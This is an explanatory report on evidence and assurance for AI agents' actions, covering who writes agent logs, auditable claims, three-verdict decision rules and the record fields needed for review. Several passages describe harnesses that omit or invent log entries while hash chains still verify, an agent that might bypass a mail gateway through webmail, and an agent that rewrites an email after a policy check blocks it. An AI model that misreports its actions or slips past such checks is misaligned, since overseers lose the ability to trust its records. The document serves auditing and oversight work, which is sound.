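# Evidence and assurance claims for the actions of AI agents

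## Agents, their records, and what assurance asks of them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out over several steps using software tools. Agents send emails, edit files and move money, often while nobody is watching. Afterwards, someone may claim that an employee approved the email, or that the agent read only the folder it had permission to read. Assurance is the work of establishing whether people who were not there, and who have no particular reason to trust the agent's operator, should believe such a claim. Auditors and safety engineers have long done this for companies and machines, and most proposals for assuring agents borrow from their methods.

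The problem became practical in 2026, because agents now act on live systems. In January, the US standards institute NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which sought advice on agents that make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". In July, agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and investigators had to reconstruct the agents' actions from records. The EU AI Act will also require high-risk systems to be built so that they can log events automatically, from December 2027 at the earliest, as Zhao notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026). Much of the research on agents' records also dates from 2026 and is in preprints. Researchers often tested their methods on their own benchmarks, and some, including Zhao, have not yet tested theirs.

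### One run and the traces it leaves

Zhao uses the example of an invented firm whose document agent is allowed to read one folder, summarise it and email documents. Suppose an employee asks the agent to summarise the folder and send the result to the firm's outside lawyer. The harness, the software that runs the agent, passes the instruction to the language model with a list of tools. The model can only return text, so it cannot open the folder itself. Instead it returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a request to list the files. The harness executes the call and sends the result back to the model, which then requests the next step. After several rounds, the model has composed a summary, the harness has saved it as a file, and the model requests an email with a recipient and an attachment. The harness shows the employee a confirmation box.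 When the employee clicks to confirm, the harness hands the message to the firm's mail gateway, the server that handles all outgoing mail, and the gateway delivers it. The model then returns a message that the summary is on its way.

A run is one such execution, from instruction to end. Engineers also call it a trajectory or a transcript, and some call the harness a scaffold. NIST describes an agent system as having the same two parts: at least one generative model, and scaffolding software that equips it with tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is therefore testing a model and a harness working together.

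A record is whatever someone keeps of a run and can read afterwards. Its writer is the party or component that produced it and could have written it differently. The records of the summary and the email have several writers.

| What remains | Who wrote it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The model's messages, including the closing sentence | The model composed them; the harness filed them | What the model put out, if the harness filed it faithfully |
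| Tool calls with their arguments | The model composed them; the harness filed them | Which actions the model requested |
| Tool results | The tool returned them; the harness filed them | What came back, for instance the text of a file |
| The click on the confirmation box | The agent's own interface | That someone using the employee's account pressed a button |
| The permission to send | The authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, where the firm runs one | Which email a signed-in person approved, and when |
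| The delivery | The mail gateway | Recipient, time and a fingerprint of the attachment |
| The summary file | The harness, through its file tool; the storage system adds a date | The final content |

A reviewer would probably open the agent's log first, and everything in that log has passed through the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for readers of such logs, therefore sorts the passages of a record by who wrote them. Its three categories are the agent's narration of what it did, tool output that the harness filed, and material that a party outside the harness wrote. Filed tool output is the deceptive category, because a line reporting that a test passed looks like a measurement, but the harness put it there and could have put something else.

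Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness, the software that runs the agent, wrote the records. Thirteen kept no record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no deletions, though the harness still wrote it. A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the other one partial credit. No human checked this property, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain, but the general picture is probably right. Systems elsewhere in a firm's infrastructure can still keep their own records of the agent's actions, as the gateway in the example does.

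Unlike a log, the changed file and the delivered email are themselves effects of the agent's actions. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The outcome establishes whether the effect exists, but usually not which steps led to it or whether anyone agreed to them.

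### Claims, evidence and four questions

A claim is a statement about an agent that can be true or false. A record is evidence when it gives a reason to believe or disbelieve a particular claim, so its strength depends on the claim. The gateway log is excellent evidence that an email went out, but it gives no reason to believe that anyone approved it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, therefore grades the evidence for each claim separately and gives no system a permanent score. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, distinguishes fourteen kinds of claim that people tend to conflate when they call a log trustworthy. These include whether a file is unchanged, where it came from, who approved it and whether the action met a policy, and each needs its own support.

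*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading the independence of audits, calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". That seems too strong for entries that count against the party that wrote them. If an agent's log shows an email to a newspaper, for example, the entry is some evidence that the agent sent it, because the operator had a reason to leave it out. Zhao's formal model assumes that the audited party may omit an action but never records one it did not take. A harness can be made to violate that assumption. Dai and colleagues programmed one to add a sentence that the AI model never produced, and it did so in 14 runs.

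In Zhao's example, the agent emails an attachment to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log records a click on the confirmation box and the gateway's log records the delivery, but the authorization server's log contains no permission that covers the email. A reviewer may ask what happened, who permitted it, whether it followed the rules, and why the agent did it.

The narrowest of these questions is what happened, and records are most useful for answering it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) limits the question to policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, and leaves out the model's internal states. The gateway's entry and the agent's entry contain the same fingerprint for the attachment, so the reviewer can conclude that this file left the firm.

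Permission needs its own record. The firm has a record of the click, which shows only that someone using the employee's account pressed a button in the agent's interface. It doesn't have a grant, which is a permission that the authorization server issues and records. A grant would show that a signed-in person had approved this recipient and this attachment before the email went out.

Whether the email met the rules depends on the rule in force on 6 March. On the same facts, the agent complied if the rule required a confirmation before sending, but not if it required a grant. An agent can therefore comply with a rule without having permission, and an employee can also approve an email that the firm's rules forbid.

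Evidence is weakest on why the agent acted as it did. A reviewer who asks the model will get a fluent answer, but Dykstra warns in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) that such explanations may be composed after the event, incomplete, or unfaithful to the process that produced the action. A document in the folder that mentioned the press address would suggest a cause without proving one. Similarly, Zhao holds that even a full set of records leaves open what the person who clicked understood or intended. An auditor can still settle questions of delivery, permission and compliance. Nian and colleagues leave "why" out of their list of an auditor's questions and ask instead who was responsible, which can mean tracing a chain from the user through the agent and a third-party add-on to an outside service.

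### What an agent did and what it can do

Operators sometimes answer a question about an agent's past action with a test result, although a test is evidence of the agent's capability or propensity rather than of what it did. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) treats an execution as a trace, a sequence of triples $(s_t, a_t, o_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the observation that came back. The claim that the agent emailed nobody but the lawyer on a given afternoon is about that afternoon's traces, which already exist, and it is false if they contain an email to anyone else. A claim about capability holds if some trace reaches the goal, so a single success establishes it. A claim about propensity is about whether the agent will take an action under the conditions in which it actually works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent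 Systems* (2026) points out that a deployer's knowledge of propensity is limited when its agent deals with other organisations' agents. The deployer cannot see inside those agents and may have to test against simulated ones, which may behave differently from those in production.

Claims about capability and propensity also require statistics that a claim about one run does not. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the agent has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Neither figure helps to decide whether the agent sent a particular email on 6 March. Conversely, one clean run shows that the task is feasible but, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes, provides little evidence about rare and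 costly failures.

Configuration files can similarly be mistaken for evidence of what an agent did. A list of tools may show that the agent could email any address, but only the record of a run can show whether it did. Nor does an approval step in the settings prove that anyone approved a particular action. *CAGE-1* (2026), an evaluation scheme for agents in companies, distinguishes between whether an agent can perform a task, whether it can do so within its authority, and whether the organisation can prove how and why it acted. Organisations probably cannot prove why an agent acted.

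### Four inherited traditions

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters responding to NIST's request widely agreed that established security practice is still relevant to agents but needs adapting. One reason, according to Dykstra, is that the older practice assumes people analyze an artifact that takes no part in the analysis. With an agent, the harness writes the log and the model supplies the account of what it did. Most methods for agent evidence come from four older traditions, and this change creates a problem at a different point in each.

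The assurance engagement comes from accounting. *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), the Australian counterpart of the international standard ISAE 3000, defines it as an engagement in which a practitioner gathers sufficient appropriate evidence to express a conclusion about how something measures up against criteria. The conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for it. The method assumes that the auditor can compare the books with sources outside the company, such as a bank or a customer. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Zhao observes that an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default. An email passes through a gateway, but an edit to a local file may leave no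 record outside the agent's log.

A safety case, a method from safety engineering, is an argument backed by evidence, often in the form of a diagram, that a system is safe for a stated use. The argument holds only if the engineers were able to list the system's hazards and the system has not changed since they examined it. Dykstra describes an agent as "a changing arrangement of model, tools, data, authority, context, and human oversight". A deployment is an agent as it actually runs, with its prompt, policies, permissions and surroundings, so replacing the model or adding a tool creates a new deployment that the old argument does not cover. The hazards are also hard to list, because an agent on the open internet may meet an unlimited range of other parties. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that evaluations built on past data can become outdated in that setting.

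Tamper-evident logging protects a record against later changes. In a hash chain, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the links that follow. A digital signature ties entries to the holder of a key. This design suits a trustworthy machine that an intruder may capture later, because it assumes that the logger recorded events accurately in the first place. An agent's harness doesn't guarantee this. In 28 runs, Dai and colleagues had a harness omit or invent content as it wrote the log, and the hash chain verified every time.

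Runtime verification grew out of software checking. An engineer writes a rule about events, for example that no email may be sent before a person approves it, and a monitoring program tests the sequence of events against the rule, during the run or afterwards. This works if the monitor can observe the events and the rule is exact enough for a program to decide whether they comply. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) includes both conditions in a test that a requirement should pass before anyone tries to enforce it at runtime. Many rules that matter to a firm are not exact enough. One of Zhao's examples is a rule that emails must disclose no identifying information. The log can record the recipient, the time and the attachment's fingerprint, but whether the summary identifies a client depends on what its sentences mean.

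## How to state a claim about an agent so that it can be checked

Inexact wording causes trouble for human reviewers as well as monitoring programs. The invented firm in Zhao's example states that "a person approves every external email". Even a reviewer with full access to the firm's systems could not test that statement as worded, because it specifies no period and leaves open whether a click in the agent's own interface counts as approval, or whether one approval can cover ten emails. The firm and a suspicious client could read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

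### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the actions should have met, and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle the claim, which the reviewer must be able to obtain, and the writer of each;
- the decision rule, which determines what findings lead to what verdict.

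"Our agent is safe" fails this definition before anyone opens a log.

The parties have to fix all four elements before anyone reads the records, because otherwise the operator can fit the claim to the evidence. If the firm found an email with a click but no grant, it could say that "approves" had always meant clicking. Similarly, under IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, a practitioner may not agree to change the terms of an engagement without reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change.

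Many operator claims have the form "every action in scope met policy P". Zhao's decision rule gives such a claim one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted when the records show that an authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records include every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the reviewer names the missing record.

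Nian and colleagues had already used a similar scheme for single actions, in which an action complies with a policy, violates it, or is undecidable. A claim about all of an agent's actions also requires coverage. A reviewer who finds that all the recorded emails comply still needs a reason to think that the agent sent no others.

An operator can also fill in all four elements without stating anything testable. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, found this problem in a related format, the record of why someone gave an item a status such as "accepted". He made 164 variants of three synthetic records, each with a single defect, and ran an automatic format check on them. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty. A person therefore has to judge whether the entries are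 specific enough to use.

### What the definition takes from auditing

The four elements adapt conditions that the IAASB requires practitioners to check before they accept an assurance engagement. These include that the subject matter is appropriate, that the criteria are suitable and that the practitioners can expect to obtain the evidence. Zhao treats the policy and its version as the criteria, the actions and period as the subject matter, and the records as the evidence. One requirement for suitable criteria is that they are reliable, which means that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "A person approves" isn't reliable until someone defines approval. If the conditions aren't met and the parties can't fix the problem, practitioners must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it.

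Zhao also borrows the distinction between occurrence and completeness from the standard on assessing risks in financial audits. In the British edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2020), occurrence means that recorded events happened and pertain to the entity, while completeness means that everything that should be in the records is there. ACCA's *The audit of assertions*, a guide for accountancy students, explains that auditors test the two in opposite directions. For occurrence, they pick entries in the ledger and trace them back to invoices and customer orders. For completeness, they start from the orders and check that each one reached the ledger. A reviewer of an agent would similarly start from entries in its log and look for the matching deliveries at the mail gateway, then start from the deliveries and look for log entries. Only the second test can find an email that the harness left out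 of the log.

Zhao leaves out materiality, sampling and auditor independence, which are all part of professional practice. Leaving them out makes the method stricter in some respects and weaker in others.

An error is material if it is large enough to matter to the people relying on the result. An auditor who finds a limited problem can give a qualified conclusion, which holds "except for" that problem. Under Zhao's harsher rule, one unapproved email among thousands contradicts the whole claim, because the firm said "every".

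Sampling is poorly suited to claims about every action, though it makes large audits practical and ACCA's tests of occurrence and completeness both begin with a sample. If an agent sent 400 emails in a month and three had no grant, a random sample of 40 would miss all three about 73% of the time. Because agents' logs are machine-readable, a program can often match every entry instead, provided the records share a common reference.

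The third omission seems the most serious. Zhao's definition names the writer of each record but places no condition on the reader, so an operator could apply the method to its own agent and publish the verdict. The IAASB, by contrast, allows practitioners to accept an engagement only if they have no reason to believe that ethical requirements, including independence, will go unmet.

### The March emails

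Zhao works through one claim in full. He constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method but provides no evidence of how well it performs. The firm's statement becomes "every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3."

| Element | Entry for the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. |
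| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment from the agent to external addresses, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent); grant log (the authorization server); delivery log (the mail gateway, which every external email must pass) |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts above. The delivery log, if complete for March, provides the coverage evidence; the grant log should contain each grant. |

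The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments and applies to only one version of the policy. It also allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. Zhao accepts such batches partly because people who must approve every action separately may start to approve whatever the machine proposes.

He then follows the claim through five states of the evidence, labelled A to E. In state A, the reviewer has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain. The March claim is undecidable because a configuration does not record what anyone sent.

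State B concerns an email of 4 March with the reference tx-19. At 10:02:11, the authorization server logged that a signed-in user had approved a grant for its recipient and attachment. The agent's log entry, at 10:02:14, names the same grant. One second later, the gateway logged the delivery and computed a fingerprint of the attachment that matches those in the other two records. Based on these three separately written records, the email met P-7. The March claim as a whole is still unsupported because the reviewer has not yet matched the month's other deliveries.

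In state C, the reviewer checks tx-23, the email to the press address on 6 March, for which the logs contain a click and a delivery but no grant. If the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued the grant, the email violated P-7 and the March claim is contradicted. That period begins before 6 March, because P-7 allows a person to approve an email in advance. The user may well have wanted the email sent when they clicked, but the draft internet standard on agent identity that the example follows states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

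In state D, the agent's log lists no grant for the email tx-31, and no surviving record contains one. However, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour, so a grant may have existed. The agent's entry also lacks the correlation identifier, a reference that links entries about the same action across different logs. Zhao's verdict for this email is "undecidable", and he considers it an error to report a violation. The reviewer should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that a rule a program can check is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every relevant step of the record, however many other events are in the log. Neither tx-23 nor tx-31 has a visible grant, and the verdicts differ only because the reviewer knows which part of the server's log is complete.

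In State E, the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three, even though its signature and hash chain both verify. The agent may have sent the missing email by a route that the harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no matching grant, so the email broke P-7 if the agent sent it. Nobody can tell whether it did, so the verdict is undecidable. A gateway record of which program sent each message could settle the question.

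Overall, tx-23 contradicts the March claim, while tx-31 and the fourth email remain undecidable. When a practitioner lacks some of the evidence but knows of a material misstatement, the IAASB likewise requires the report to describe both. Without tx-23, the claim would have been undecidable rather than supported.

Zhao proposes a test of the method but has not run it. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole records and re-sign a shortened log. They would count the correct verdicts and the false contradictions, and time each check. Until someone runs the test, it is unclear how often two reviewers with the same worksheet would agree.

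### Why one exception is enough and a clean log is not

A short proof establishes the difference between contradicting and supporting a claim. Zhao defines a world as one possible history of the period, including the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Let $R(w)$ be the records that the reviewer reads in world $w$, and let $d$ be the decision rule, so the verdict is $d(R(w))$. Suppose the claim is true in world $w_1$ and false in world $w_2$, but the records are identical, $R(w_1) = R(w_2)$. The rule must then return the same verdict in both worlds. Since "supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$, a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

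For example, suppose an agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant. In a second case, it also sends *c*, which has no grant, and the harness leaves *c* out of the log. The log shows the same two emails in both cases, so a reviewer who has only that log cannot tell which case occurred. If the gateway recorded *c*, the reviewer could use its records to tell the two cases apart.

Contradicting a claim requires much less evidence than establishing it. If the records establish one action in scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, then the action took place without a grant in every world that fits those records. The claim is therefore false in all of them, even if records for other emails are missing.

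To support the claim, the reviewer has to rule out hidden violations. If the agent could send a violating email that the harness leaves out of its log, without changing the records from other writers, the reviewer would see the same records as if the claim were true. The lemma then applies, and the verdict is undecidable. The reviewer therefore needs a record that the email would have changed, such as a gateway log. A signature or hash chain on the agent's log cannot replace that record, because omitting the email leaves every logged entry unchanged. Likewise, if only the agent's interface recorded approvals, the records could be the same even if no person approved anything.

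These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A gateway log supports the claim only if no email can bypass the gateway. An agent with a web browser might be able to bypass it by sending email from a private webmail account.

Soundness is also a stricter standard than auditors apply in practice. IAASB describes evidence as ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive", and an auditor gives an opinion once the risk of error is acceptably low. An undecidable claim may still be very probably true, and a reviewer may have good reasons to believe a careful operator with a long clean history. The proof shows only that the operator's own log cannot rule out that the claim is false. Zhao's three verdicts cannot express how probable a claim is, which is a limitation for anyone who must decide from incomplete records.

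### If the assumptions fail

The results depend on assumptions about who can falsify what. One is that the audited party, which Zhao defines as the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions from its records but never invents them. The others are that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through their systems, that the audited party cannot alter those records, and that an approval under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder.

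State C depends on the assumption that the audited party invents nothing. The gateway shows that tx-23 left the agent's account, but people may be able to use that account too, as in state E, so only the agent's own entry establishes that the agent sent the email. Dai and colleagues showed that harnesses can write false entries. If this one did, a person may have sent tx-23 by hand. Without the assumption, the strict verdict would therefore be undecidable. In practice, the contradiction would probably stand because the entry counts against the operator. A faulty or hacked harness might still produce such an entry, however.

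Errors by the independent writers can affect either verdict. If the authorization server issues a grant but fails to log it, a compliant email looks like a violation. If the gateway fails to log a delivery, a violating email can be missing from the record, and the claim may seem supported. The reviewer therefore needs some evidence that those systems work. If two employees share a password, the reviewer also can't tell from a matching grant which of them approved the email.

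Independence also depends on who is checking the claim. In the March case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. For an internal review, it is reasonable to treat both as independent of the team that runs the agent. A client who distrusts the whole firm would treat the firm as the audited party, and all three logs come from inside the firm. By the same proof, the March claim could be supported for that client only if an outside organisation kept at least some of the records.

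### Six claims that operators make

Zhao applies the definition to six common claims. Several require an outside log, which is a record of the same actions kept by a component that the harness does not control.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run's record for the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as an approval step, that match the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model also covers the controls around it |
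| "Every external action is logged." | A comparison in both directions between the agent's log and an outside log that every such action must reach, including details such as the recipient | Whether some action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | For each transmission, a user-approved grant that covers its details and was valid at the time | What the person understood; who is legally responsible |
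| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text and version in force, applied to the evidence for the previous two claims | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | A check of signatures and hash chain against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus an outside log to test completeness | Whether the log really is tamper-proof; events that no outside log covers |
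| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The name and version of what the evaluators tested, a comparison with a trivial baseline for each data source, and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment or data source |

The claims about logging and approval often fail because of a small detail. The draft standard on agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, which include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. An operator could follow the draft exactly and still keep a log that shows the agent asked to send an email but not to whom, which would not be enough to settle the March claim.

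The claim about evaluation concerns a test result rather than past actions, so the three verdicts for policy claims don't apply directly. Zhao illustrates it with CatchBench, his own group's benchmark, part of which tests methods for detecting over-privilege, meaning configurations that give an agent more access than its task requires. It contains 1,187 configurations from six sources. One method, which combines five rules, has an overall F1 score of 0.654. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. The method's score ranges from 0.411 to 0.961 across the sources. A trivial method that flags every configuration scores 0.601 overall and does slightly better than the five rules on two of the six sources. On the source where the five rules score highest, a rule that looks only at the order in which the configuration declares things gets a perfect score, so the high score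 there reflects how the dataset was built. A buyer who saw only the overall score would learn almost nothing about whether the method would work on their own agents.

### Whether checkable claims miss the point

One could object that claims narrow enough to check are not the ones people care about. For example, a client wants to know whether the agent is safe with confidential documents, but the reviewer reports only on how the agent handled attachments in March.

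The March case supports the objection. P-7 covers only emails with attachments, so the claim could still be supported if the agent pasted its whole summary into the body of an email to a newspaper. An approved attachment would meet P-7 even if it identified a client who should have remained anonymous. An operator could choose its policies to get a good result, since Zhao's definition requires a policy and a version but does not require that the policy matter to anyone.

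Auditing has rules against this, and Zhao adopts only some of them. IAASB requires criteria to be relevant to users' decisions and complete, meaning they omit no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. Criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report. The standard also discusses a company that asks for assurance on its successful sustainability programmes but leaves more significant programmes with worse results unreported, and suggests that the practitioner consider whether such a partial report would meet users' needs. An engagement is also more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria. It would therefore help if clients, rather than operators, chose which claims about an agent to test.

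The claim "our agent is safe" can't be checked as it stands. Someone who makes it presumably has in mind certain harms, conditions of use and a tolerable rate of failure. Stating these gives several narrower claims. Some concern past actions and may be auditable. Others concern what the agent would do in new situations, which can't be established from logs of past runs. Whether the narrower claims together justify the word "safe" needs a separate argument, which belongs in an assurance case.

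Readers may also treat a narrow verdict as a broad one. Brandes warns that people read "released" as "cleared for any use", and "supported" can be misread the same way. Zhao recommends that operators keep the completed worksheet with each public claim. The worksheet has a field for what cannot be checked, which for the March claim lists the user's understanding and intentions, and legal responsibility. It doesn't mention emails without attachments, which the firm's original statement covered and the rewritten claim dropped. The firm should add them and show clients the list, because a client who remembers the original promise may not otherwise notice that part of it went untested.

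## What a record must contain to reconstruct an action

The reviewer could not settle the case of tx-31 because the server's log for that hour was gone and the agent's entry lacked a reference number. Engineers decide what an agent's log will contain long before anyone makes a claim about the agent's actions, and leaving out a field can make a class of claims impossible to settle.

### The fields of one tool call

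Zhao's sample log entry for tx-19, the March email that met the firm's policy, contains the agent's name and version, the user, the tool and its arguments, the grant, the time and the correlation identifier. These fields are enough to support his claim about March. Someone investigating a complaint would want more, so the table adds four invented fields, marked with an asterisk.

| Field | Entry for tx-19 | What a reviewer could not answer without it |
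|---|---|---|
| Agent | doc-agent, version 2.4.1 | Which of the firm's agents acted? |
| Principal, the person it acted for | user:alvarez | On whose behalf did it act? |
| Model and tool versions* | Identifiers of both | Was this the deployment that the firm had tested? |
| Action and arguments | Send an email; recipient; fingerprint of the attachment | What went where? |
| Inputs read beforehand* | Files opened, with fingerprints | Had the agent seen a confidential file or a planted instruction? |
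| Policy version* | P-7, version 3 | Which rule applied? |
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Which grant and which delivery belong to this entry? |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 | Did the approval come before the email? |
| Result* | Gateway accepted the message | Did the email go out? |

If the harness leaves out only the arguments, the entry still shows that the agent sent an email for this user at 10:02:14 and still includes a grant. But a reviewer can't tell from the entry whether the summary went to the lawyer or to a newspaper.

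Another record may supply the missing field. Nian and colleagues count a field as recoverable if any entry about the same action preserves it, and the gateway's log contains the recipient. The reviewer must first use the correlation identifier to establish that the gateway's entry concerns the same email. Without an identifier, the time and the fingerprint may be enough to match the entries, unless the agent sent the same file twice in quick succession.

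If a tool call to send an email times out and the harness repeats it, the log shows two requests but not whether one email or two were sent. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026), from Nokia Bell Labs, proposes that the harness attach an idempotency key. This identifier stays the same across retries, so the receiving system can recognise a duplicate and act only once.

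Inputs are harder to record usefully. According to Nian and colleagues, a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on. If an agent opened twelve files before sending an email, a reviewer can see from the trace which files could have influenced the email, but has to infer which ones did.

An agent can also change while its version numbers stay the same. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, they found an add-on that instructed the agent to edit its own memory file, which influences its behaviour in later sessions. Such an edit doesn't change the model or tool versions, so a record that identifies the deployment should include a fingerprint of the agent's memory.

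Timestamps from different systems need to be compared with care because the systems' clocks may disagree. The authorization server logged the approval of tx-19 three seconds before the agent logged the email. If the two clocks had differed by five seconds, the records could have shown the approval after the email.

### Five dimensions of an auditable run

Nian and colleagues offer a way to measure how much of a run a record preserves. They start from the verdict that an auditor should be able to give, which they write as

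$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action, $c$ its context, $\nu$ whether it complied with a stated policy, $r$ who or what was responsible, and $\sigma$ the protection of the record. Each element corresponds to one dimension of auditability, and each dimension has two measures.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: the average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. |
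| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of the run's phases that the record shows. Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time. |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The share of policies that the record can decide; the delay before a violation can be determined. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The share of actions with a complete responsibility chain; the average length of chain recovered. |
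| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against alteration, graded from none to signed; the time needed to verify it. |

A record needs to cover an action's whole lifecycle because the same action can look different in context. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy throughout or tried to get around it.

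A responsibility chain runs from the component that carried out an action back to the person or system that started it. Suppose agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. A log that contains only B's call identifies the immediate executor but not who set the task or how the add-on came to be used. If several agents jointly cause an outcome, the chain becomes a network of influences, which is harder to reconstruct.

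In an invented run, a document agent takes five policy-relevant actions. Reconstructing each one requires four fields: who acted, what the action applied to, when it happened and what resulted.

| Action in the invented run | In the record? | Necessary fields preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the case summary | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Reads the client list | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Tries to send an email, which a policy check blocks | No | – |
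| Obtains a person's approval | Yes | 3 of 4: the record omits what the person approved |
| Sends a changed email | Yes | 3 of 4: the record omits the recipient and attachment |

Four of the five actions appear in the record, so the action coverage rate is

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

Record fidelity is an average over the four recorded actions:

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{4}{4} + \frac{4}{4} + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\right) = 0.875$$

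This record doesn't show whether the person approved the email that the agent sent, even though both scores are fairly high. The average gives every field the same weight, but the two missing fields are the decisive ones. The measure of policy checkability would reveal the problem, because a rule requiring approval of each email's contents would be undecidable. If reading, the blocked attempt, approval and sending count as four phases, phase coverage is 0.75 and the gap burden is one step. Gap burden is useful in long runs, where a phase coverage of 0.9 could mean that one step is missing or a thousand.

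Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if its main measures all meet thresholds chosen for the deployment, so good coverage can't compensate for poor fidelity. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and they haven't yet done an audit that measures all five dimensions on one deployed system.

A more basic difficulty is that the agent's log can't supply the denominator of the coverage rate, which is the total number of actions. We can count the blocked email as missing only because the example includes it as an action. Engineers can calculate coverage in a test where they know every action, but in live use they need another source for the total. Similarly, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge, phase coverage alone does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that the harness failed to record.

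### Whether a record is enough for the question

These measures describe a record in general, while a reviewer needs to know whether it can answer a particular question. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tested how often simple rules get this wrong. He built 64 synthetic cases, each with one decision by an agent, records of it in one of eight formats, and a question about it. The formats include provenance graphs, signed delegation tokens and the logs of a firewall for tool calls. The questions fall into eight families:

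- who acted;
- on whose authority;
- what the agent requested, and what it then executed;
- which policy applied;
- what the decision was based on;
- which data or resources the agent touched;
- which versions were in force;
- how strongly the evidence is verified.

One eighth of the cases had complete records. In the others, a program damaged the records in one of seven ways. It removed the delegation chain, the policy records or the version information; introduced contradictory identities; or cut links between entries. In the most severe conditions, it kept only the final action or only documentation written afterwards.

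In every case, the evidence for each of the eight properties was then labelled according to fixed rules. A record counts as sufficient only if every property required to answer the question is fully established. The overclaim rate is the share of all cases in which a scorer calls the record sufficient although a required property is not established.

| Scorer | Records called sufficient | Wrongly | Overclaim rate |
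|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace? | 56 of 64 | 48 | 0.75 |
| Does the record fit a schema? | 56 of 64 | 48 | 0.75 |
| Is there a ledger or signed entry? | 40 of 64 | 32 | 0.50 |
| Are four standard kinds of document all present? | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0 |
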